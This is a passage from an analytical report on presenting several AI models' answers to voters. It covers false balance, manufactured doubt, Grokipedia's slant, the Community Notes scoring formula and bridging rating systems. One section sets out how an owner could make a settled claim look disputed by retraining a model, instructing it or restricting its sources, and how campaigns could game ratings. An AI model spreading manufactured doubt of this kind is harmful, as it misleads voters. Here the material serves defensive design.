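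*Showing reasons before verdicts* would reverse the order that He and colleagues used, in which every reply began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". For the wage measure, readers could first see the evidence behind each estimate of job losses and rate its strength. The display would then reveal the estimates and the models' names. However, the evidence may give away the conclusion. Encouraging people to think harder may also not be enough, since different reasoning conditions in the third ChatGPT study did not consistently affect how selectively people chose arguments.

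Readers also need reasons they can check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's fact-checks named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. A display where voters judge the reasons first would have to include named sources for each model's answer.

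## False balance and manufactured doubt

A partisan can find a welcome answer if just one model on the panel gives it. If the display gives that model as much space as all the others combined, it can also mislead voters who have no preferred answer. Journalists have long faced this problem, known as *false balance*. It means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one, for example by interviewing one scientist who thinks humans are warming the climate and one who denies it.

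In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff criticized false balance in leading US newspapers' coverage of global warming. Koehler wrote in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) that such critics fear reporters automatically look for two sides. He noted that about 97% of scientific reports supported the view that humans were causing global warming, yet many news reports included people who denied it.

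Reporters can create false balance without meaning to mislead anyone, whereas *manufactured doubt* is disagreement that someone produces on purpose to make a settled matter look open. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history *Merchants of Doubt* describes campaigns that presented the science of smoking, and later of climate change, as unsettled. The two can reinforce each other, since a campaign that supplies a willing expert gives reporters a second side to quote.

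### An expert count with two comments beside it

A newspaper could quote both sides and also report how many experts hold each view. Koehler tested whether that is enough. He showed 393 US adults one of four economic claims, with a table of how a panel of economists had responded:

| Claim | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
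| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants saw only the table. Others also saw a comment from one economist on each side, and knew how Koehler had chosen them. The comments made people see less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but made little difference on the two claims that divided the economists. They also made people less likely to think economists agreed enough about the carbon tax and taxi fares to guide government policy.

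Whether the table came before or after the comments did not significantly change how much agreement people perceived, so moving the count to the top of a display might not help. However, the comments' effect was fairly small, and it was not significant when participants predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree. The comments may therefore have changed people's impression of a dispute more than their grasp of the numbers.

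Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Opposing comments made participants less able to distinguish films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two experiments and 0.59 in a third, where participants had to rate each comment. Voters who read the models' answers closely might therefore be more affected than those who skim.

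One possible explanation is that two opposing comments lead people to picture two camps and move towards the middle. Koehler suggested showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who held each view, but did not test this.

### Ratios, warnings and statements about the evidence

A similar idea failed in a televised format. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), 887 people, mostly students, watched mock debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. Some debates had three guests who supported vaccination and three who opposed it, while others had five supporters and one opponent.

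The debates lowered people's willingness to get vaccinated, and the researchers found no evidence that the five-to-one ratio of guests reduced this effect. In the third experiment every guest spoke, and the ratio still made no significant difference. At least 80% of participants in the two larger experiments could recall how many guests were on a given side, so most had noticed the ratio.

Explaining false balance to people before the debate worked better. In both experiments that tested it, the explanation reduced the damage to people's confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get it, but it protected their general attitude towards vaccination in only one of them. The effects were small. The explanation did not state whether the debate was falsely balanced, so the same text could appear above any comparison display.

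Experiments on climate change also favor telling readers which position the evidence supports. Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian arguments lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when presented alongside the consensus view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. The estimates did not drop among participants who then read a statement of the weight of evidence. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, explaining false balance in advance protected readers of falsely balanced articles, and information about the consensus protected them even more.

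These findings seem to conflict with Koehler's, but that may be because the studies made different comparisons. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* shows why the choice of comparison matters. A message about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of agreement by about 20 percentage points. When a misleading message followed, their final estimates were only half a point above where they had started. When people also received a detailed warning about such misinformation, their final estimates were about 13 points above where they had started.

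The people who received the warning ended up better informed than they began, but about seven points below those who saw only the consensus message. Koehler measured the second kind of difference, because everyone in his experiment saw the expert count. Stating the evidence can therefore help readers without removing all the harm of presenting an unjustified second side.

### Which kinds of uncertainty reduce belief

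Disagreement among experts seems to reduce belief more consistently than other kinds of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the negative effects on belief, credibility and willingness to follow advice came from portraying disagreement or controversy. Numerical ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none.

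The review also reports that disagreement never had a positive effect, though its table lists one study in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. The review counts significant results without pooling effect sizes, and many of the experiments were small.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled results from 43 articles and found less contrast between disagreement and numerical uncertainty. Disagreement lowered support for the message by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15. Neither affected credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies.

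These results give designers little reason to hide uncertainty to protect trust. The small drops in belief are harmful only when the message deserved more belief. If economists are divided about the wage measure, a display that makes voters less sure about its effect on jobs has informed them.

### The same five answers in three layouts

The experiments on false balance used human experts, so applying their findings to AI models takes some inference. Suppose a voter asks five models whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming. Models A to D answer yes. Model E answers that scientists still disagree and that the sun may explain much of the warming.

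A display could use two equal columns:

| Humans are the main cause | Scientists still disagree |
|---|---|
| "Greenhouse gases from human activity explain most of the warming." | "The sun may explain much of the warming." |

It could give each model a row:

| Model | Main cause |
|---|---|
| A | Human activity |
| B | Human activity |
| C | Human activity |
| D | Human activity |
| E | Scientists disagree; perhaps the sun |

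Or it could organize the answers by the evidence behind them:

| Answer | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity | Supported by about 97% of scientific reports, with links to major assessments | A, B, C, D |
| Scientists disagree; perhaps the sun | Model E names no source | E |

The two columns hide the four-to-one split and make Model E look like one of two equal sides in an unresolved dispute. Koehler's results suggest that stating "4 of 5 models" would only partly correct that impression.

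The rows preserve the ratio of agreeing to dissenting models, which can differ from the ratio among scientists. One dissenter in a panel of five is 20%, but if 3% of experts dissented, a panel would need about 33 models for one dissenter to be proportionate. Still, in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a single dissent among five AI advisers did not lower people's confidence, so rows may do less harm than columns.

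The evidence table most resembles the statements that helped in the climate experiments. It also shows readers why the answers deserve different weight, which a count of models cannot do.

For the wage measure's effect on jobs, two equal columns might be the fairest layout. In Koehler's table, 38% of the economists agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make jobs noticeably harder to find, and 36% disagreed. If four of five models predicted small job losses, giving each model a row would make it look as if most economists agreed. Those survey answers are more than ten years old, so a designer would need newer ones, but the layout should still reflect how divided economists are.

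### How an owner could create a disagreement

Someone could make a settled claim look disputed by changing a single widely used model. They could retrain it to dispute the claim, instruct it to mention a controversy, or restrict the sources it searches. If a display shows "all models agree" only when the panel is unanimous, whoever controls one model can remove that label from any claim. In a layout with one column for each side, one altered model out of five would also fill half the screen instead of a fifth.

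Companies have already used some of these methods to make chatbots more conservative. According to Brookings, the companies behind Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search set out to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots. Because most models lean left in American tests, these companies can reasonably argue that a conservative model corrects a false consensus, though this argument is weaker when the model gets facts wrong.

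In the Brookings tests, Arya's answers to 42.5% of the questions varied from one run to the next. If a panel of models included Arya, a voter could see a disagreement that disappeared when they refreshed the page. Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity, cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet its quiz answers placed it on the left. Restricting its sources apparently did not change its overall lean.

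Owners can also change a particular answer quickly. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". This is good evidence that an owner intended to change an answer, but the question depends on values, so the change did not make a settled fact look doubtful.

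Governments can also apply pressure. An executive order from the Trump administration limits federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings objects that the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological biases. The order does not prove that companies gave in to the pressure, and mainstream chatbots other than Grok had not become noticeably more conservative.

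### Slant without proof of intent

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a text. Its owner, xAI, presents it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used software to estimate whether each sentence's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's text was more conservative than Wikipedia's in 89% of Republicans' biographies and 53% of Democrats'.

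For politicians with voting records in Congress, the apparent lean of the text tracked the politician's ideology about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies appeared further left on Grokipedia, and the most conservative ones' appeared further right. The software could not fully separate taking a side from describing a politician's positions, but some examples do suggest slanted wording. For instance, Grokipedia introduces Ohio's governor as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", where Wikipedia reports that he signed an abortion law.

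Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favoured politicians Musk had supported. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172 on their scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. Chance could easily explain that gap. The result is evidence against a motive to favour those politicians, but it can't show whether anyone at xAI wanted the encyclopedia to be slanted in general.

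In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models judge articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Even Grok found more bias in Grokipedia, though by the smallest margin. Unlike Koch and Posztos, Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia was less favourable to socially liberal politicians, perhaps because they studied many countries and measured how favourable an article was to its subject.

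A slanted source matters to a voter whether or not its owner intended the slant. According to a count cited by Koch and Posztos, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. A slant in Grokipedia could therefore reach several models at once and make them agree with each other.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Giving little space to an answer that only one model supports can guard against manufactured doubt, but it would have hidden the correct answer in the Nevada test, where four of the five chatbots were wrong.

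Suppose five models answer 1,000 yes/no questions about voting rules. On 900 of these, each model is right 95% of the time. On the other 100, many websites repeat an outdated rule, and each model is right only 20% of the time. Within each group of questions, the models' errors are independent. On about 225 questions, exactly one model would disagree with the other four, and that model would be right on about 41 of them, or 18%. If the models had the same overall accuracy but all their errors were independent, a lone dissenter would be right only 0.3% of the time.

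Hiding every lone dissent would hide 41 correct answers, but giving each dissent half the screen would also give that space to 184 wrong answers. A link to the official source avoids this choice for voting rules. In Nevada, the state's rule would have shown that the single dissenting model was right.

### Rules for joining the panel

Designers could require every model to cite a source before they display its dissent as a serious alternative, but the source must also support the claim. When Brookings asked about public funding for broadcasters, Truth Search cited one article on the subject and others about education, Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. A display that counted links would have treated this answer as well supported.

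Designers could also set rules for which models may join the panel:

- *Accuracy*: every model answers the same questions about deadlines, the text of measures and established facts.
- *Consistency*: a model must give similar answers when testers repeat the same question.
- *Disclosure*: the developer names the underlying model and any limits on its sources.
- *Retesting*: a model takes the tests again after each update.

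Under these rules, a model that opposed the wage measure could qualify if it described the measure accurately. Arya might fail the consistency test, Truth Search would have to disclose its use of Perplexity, and Grok would have needed retesting after its overnight change.

A model's average accuracy may not reveal manufactured doubt. If an owner made a model get one more of 200 test questions wrong, its accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. The display's operators would therefore need to check the evidence for each disputed claim, even after a model had passed the accuracy test.

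Even a well-supported statement of the evidence won't persuade everyone. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which stronger scientific agreement reduced support for environmental policy among people with little trust in scientists, possibly because it looked like collusion. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of agreement by about 10 percentage points, but it found no evidence that this increased support for vaccination. That lack of evidence for increased support matters less for a display meant to inform voters rather than change their policy views.

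### Who would decide

Another AI model would be a poor judge of which models are neutral enough to join the panel. Among the judges used by Vlahos and colleagues, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the choice of judge could largely determine which models passed. A developer with its own model on the panel would have a conflict of interest, and a government could define neutrality in a way that favoured its supporters.

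The law gives a state office the authority to settle a question about a registration deadline, but climate science has no equivalent authority that all voters accept. If both political sides had to approve every source, a campaign could keep a settled claim off the evidence table by refusing to approve the sources for it.

The display's operator therefore has to choose which scientific assessments to accept. It could publish the test questions, the accepted sources and its reasons for each exclusion, so that a developer whose model was excluded could point out mistakes. The operator would still have considerable power over what voters see as settled.

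## Displays that show agreement across political camps

The operator of a comparison display could let voters decide which claims the models' answers have in common. In a *bridging* system, a statement ranks high when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. A majority vote counts approvals regardless of who gives them, so one large camp can win with a statement that everyone else rejects.

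In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides a bridging system, including social media rankings, online consultations and citizens' panels. They stress that the goal is to make conflict more constructive, and that people need not come to agree. A bridging display for a ballot measure would succeed if supporters and opponents accepted the same description of their disagreement.

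### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest working example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

X's algorithm predicts each rating with a formula that Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out:

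predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The global mean is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater term is higher for people who rate generously. The viewpoint factors capture the part of a rating that comes from taking sides. The algorithm infers raters' factors from which notes they liked in the past, without being given their voting records, and on X these factors closely match political ideology. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the algorithm accounts for everything else, and it determines whether the public sees the note.

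The algorithm finds the values by minimizing its squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the note term (0.15) as on the viewpoint factors (0.03), so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. In the published rules, a note appears when its term reaches 0.40 and disappears if the term falls below about 0.39. X also applies other checks and keeps changing the system. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) mentions a new scoring method that X began piloting in November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly.

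### Six raters and two notes

Suppose a post claims that the minimum-wage measure "will wipe out small businesses". Note A calls this scaremongering by the restaurant lobby. Note B gives an estimate of up to 20,000 lost jobs and adds that this is less than 1% of the state's three million.

Six people rate both notes. Based on their past ratings, four have a viewpoint factor of −1 and two have a factor of +1. The example sets the global mean to 0.20 and every rater term to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

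| | Viewpoint factor | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rater 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater 6 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average rating | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | | −0.50 | 0.06 |
| Note term | | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The two notes have the same average rating, and Note A has more "helpful" votes, four to three. But viewpoint can almost perfectly explain Note A's ratings. The formula predicts 0.20 + 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.99 for the first four raters and 0.20 + 0.29 − 0.50 = −0.01 for the other two. Note B's ratings have little to do with viewpoint, so more of its approval goes into the note term. As a result, only Note B passes the threshold of 0.40.

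On X, six ratings would be too few, since a note effectively needs at least ten before it can appear.

### What happens to notes on X

Only 10.0% of the 437,396 notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, written up to mid-2024, ever appeared publicly on a post. Later figures in R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* imply almost the same share for September 2025 to March 2026. Some of the unpublished notes never attracted enough raters. Others had plenty of support, but the algorithm blocked them because it came from only one side. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* argues that such programs fail on divisive topics because they require people who disagree about the topic to agree that a post is misleading.

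Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes that appeared publicly later disappeared, and that notes on political or health posts were especially likely to. Making a note public could break down the agreement that had made it visible, because raters who shared its writer's viewpoint then gave it more support, while those with opposing views rated it down more often.

Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers' AI systems propose notes, though people still decide which ones appear. R Street Institute reports that 18.0% of AI-written notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. On political topics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%.

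A field test by Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, seems to show the opposite. Their AI writer produced 1,614 notes over three months, and 13.07% of them appeared, compared with 18.02% of human notes on the same posts. The two comparisons cover different notes. R Street Institute included every human note on X, many on posts that few people saw or that needed no correction. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but their system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of notes, most human notes were therefore written earlier and collected more ratings.

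When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, the AI notes did better, but their advantage varied with the raters' politics. In their model, the advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral raters, almost the same among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Right-leaning raters may have disliked the notes' sources or framing, or they may have distrusted the label that marks AI notes. The study cannot separate these explanations.

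Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the Community Notes visible to the public on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. X's team built the biggest contributor, the Community Writer, on versions of Grok. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June.

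Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe human raters as the final authority. On 42% of posts with a displayed note, only AI systems had proposed one. The researchers take this as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative, but people may also have had no time to write one, because the Community Writer often submits first. Raters can reject AI-written notes, but a handful of operators increasingly determine which notes they can choose from. An election display that used AI models to draft claims would have the same weakness.

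### Polis and the Habermas Machine

Community Notes reduces political differences to a single scale, while Polis can show several opinion groups. Polis is an open-source tool that organizers have used for public consultations on digital policy in Taiwan. Participants write short comments and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who voted alike and shows how much support each comment has in each group, as Ovadya and Thorburn describe.

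A designer could rank comments by multiplying two political camps' approval rates. Suppose 95% of one camp and 35% of the other approve of the first comment, while 60% of each approve of the second. If the camps are equal in size, the first comment has more support overall (65% compared with 60%). But the products are 0.33 and 0.36, so the second ranks higher.

An earlier Australian system, YourView, applied similar ideas to the 2013 federal election. Before the vote, it gave people short explanations of policy proposals and let them comment for or against each proposal, vote on other people's comments and vote on the proposal itself. It reported the plain percentage in favour beside a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave more weight to participants with high credibility scores. Anyone who doubted the scores therefore had a reason to dismiss the weighted percentage.

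Polis and Community Notes choose among existing statements, while the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. Members then criticize that statement, and the system revises it.

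The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together after the discussion. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. But the researchers gave the role of human mediator to participants, so the 56% does not show that the machine outperforms professionals. The machine also does not check facts, so if a group shares a mistaken belief about the effects of a minimum wage, it could produce a well-written statement of that belief.

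A broader criticism of such tools is that they treat agreement as the main goal. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, warn that premature consensus can silence disagreement and make a decision seem less legitimate. To keep disagreement visible, they built a display that places people along a line by their predicted support for a policy. Users can click on a person to hear about the experiences behind that person's view.

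In an experiment with 181 people on workplace policies, including the minimum wage, this display increased participants' trust, their understanding of other people's views and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even when the outcome went against their preference. It did not consistently make people more willing to engage with each other, partly because it sometimes drew attention to their divisions. Fulay and colleagues suggest adding features that show common ground.

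### A bridging display for the wage measure

A comparison display could do both by putting shared claims beside the remaining disputes. It would work in four steps:

1. Software extracts the claims from the panel's answers and merges the duplicates.
2. The operator recruits raters who support the measure, oppose it or are undecided.
3. Raters see each claim and its source without the model's name, and judge whether the claim is accurate and useful to someone deciding how to vote.
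4. The display lists claims that both camps approve as shared, and claims that divide them as disputed.

With invented ratings, the result for the wage measure might look like this:

| Claim from the models' answers | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wage would rise from $12 to $17 over three years | 96% | 95% | Shared |
| About 300,000 people earn less than $17 | 88% | 79% | Shared |
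| One estimate puts job losses at up to 20,000, out of three million jobs | 71% | 74% | Shared |
| Job losses would be small | 83% | 22% | Disputed |
| The measure would devastate small employers | 14% | 68% | Disputed |

In this example, opponents accept a figure for job losses but not the word "small", so the operator can use the ratings to choose the wording. A tally of the models' answers could not show which wording opponents accept.

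Supporters of a measure could judge whether the display presents the case for it fairly, and opponents could do the same for the case against. Raters would not have to agree on how to vote. Each side would have some control over how its reasons are presented to the other side's voters.

The rating work is manageable if the operator assigns claims to raters. A ballot with ten measures would need 6,000 ratings, assuming 20 claims per measure and 30 ratings per claim. Volunteers who choose what to rate are less efficient. R Street Institute found that X's raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI-written note that appeared and 908 for every human-written one.

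### Why a panel of models cannot do the rating

Bridging depends on raters with differing views. Having the models rate each other's claims would be cheaper, but models that share a political lean may not have them. In the Community Notes formula, unanimous approval can count for very different amounts depending on how much the raters' views differ.

Suppose five models all rate Note A as helpful. If the algorithm has learned from earlier ratings that each model has a viewpoint factor of −1, it attributes most of their approval to viewpoint and gives the note a term of only 0.13. If it has no information about the models' views, it treats them as neutral and gives the note a term of 0.78, far above the threshold. A system in which only these models rated notes would also treat them as neutral, because it would have no disagreement from which to learn that they lean the same way, and so it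 would present false consensus as agreement across camps.

Choosing models from different companies would not solve this, and neither would instructing one to answer as a conservative. Its answers would reflect its own idea of what conservatives think, and only real conservatives could show where that idea was wrong. The results on X suggest that it might often be wrong, since Li and Bakker's notes had their smallest advantage among right-leaning raters. *GitSearch* (2026) found that AI systems for writing notes cited sources that leaned left of centre on average. It also used an AI judge for some diagnostic tests but relied on human ratings for its main conclusions.

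Models can still save raters' time. The Community Writer uses a model to predict whether people will find a note helpful, and discards drafts that score badly. Even so, only 8% to 11% of the posts for which it submitted a first note ended up with a displayed note. Many of its other notes probably had too few ratings, so this figure doesn't reliably measure how accurate the predictions are, but it is a good reason to let people make the final decision.

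### When both camps are wrong

Agreement across camps does not prove that a claim is true. Supporters and opponents of the wage measure could both believe that voter registration closes in October when their state allows it until Election Day. One camp might also reject a true claim, such as that humans are causing climate change. The display would then list settled science as disputed, which is a form of false balance.

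Community Notes has a better record than this objection suggests. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on Covid-19 vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. But we can infer little from that figure about how many accurate notes the system withheld. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that there is no ground truth for a note's quality, so researchers mostly have to judge the algorithm by its consistency.

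The best answer is to limit what raters decide. The operator should take a registration deadline from the state, whatever raters think of it. For scientific claims, the operator could add each camp's approval to an evidence table like the earlier one on climate change. Voters could then see that opponents reject a claim without concluding that scientists do.

### Bland statements

Vague claims may outrank useful ones because few people object to them. "The measure would affect workers and businesses" would probably win approval from every camp. X's system is partly protected against this because raters judge whether a note is helpful, and they are unlikely to find an empty note helpful. According to R Street Institute, their most common complaint about AI-written notes was that the notes were unnecessary. An election display could ask raters about usefulness separately from accuracy and require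 each shared claim to contain a number, a date or a specific legal effect. The list of disputes also helps by showing voters what the shared claims leave out.

### Slow ratings

Notes on X that received a verdict typically took about six hours to get one, and some never did. That delay is serious for a viral post but minor for a ballot measure, whose text is usually public for months, so raters can finish before most voters start asking about it. The operator could also attach ratings to claims rather than to models, so that a new model's answer would need ratings only for claims that hadn't already been rated.

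Late news is harder to handle. If a court changes the registration deadline on the Friday before the election, the display should link to the state's notice immediately, without waiting for raters.

### Organized raters

Campaigns would have a strong motive to influence the ratings, and the formula is vulnerable to this. It treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes, and Goyal and colleagues observe that neutral raters' judgements affect a note's score the most. A campaign could therefore recruit new accounts whose politics the algorithm has not yet estimated. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that newcomers must build a record of ratings before they may write notes, but this rule restricts writing notes more than rating them.

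Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings match the estimated quality of notes, after adjusting for ideology. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard model. It was also more robust to simulated attacks. However, raters who are right when most others are wrong could lose influence.

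As a simpler defence, the operator of an election display could select raters at random from the voter roll, as organizers of citizens' panels often do, instead of letting anyone sign up. Closing the ratings before the display goes public would also prevent the kind of partisan reaction that removes many notes on X.

### People outside the two camps

A scale with two ends can hide people who belong at neither end. Goyal and colleagues defend the single scale on the grounds that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congress votes, and that adding dimensions to such sparse data may only add noise. But members of Congress vote within parties, and ordinary voters may combine views that legislators rarely do.

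Suppose the models generate the claim that the measure would give a raise to everyone paid less than $17, and large majorities of supporters and opponents approve of that claim. If the measure exempts tipped workers, the claim is false, and a waiter would know it. But waiters may vote on both sides and make up only a small share of the raters, so their objections would barely change either camp's score.

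Showing approval for more groups, as Polis does, would make such objections easier to see. But if every group had to approve a claim, fewer claims would make the shared list. If each group had an independent 90% chance of approving a claim, two groups would both approve it 81% of the time, but eight would all approve it only 43% of the time. The operator could instead keep the two-camp rule for the shared list and let raters give a reason when they reject a claim. If even one waiter commented that the measure exempts tipped workers, the operator could check the measure's text and correct the claim.
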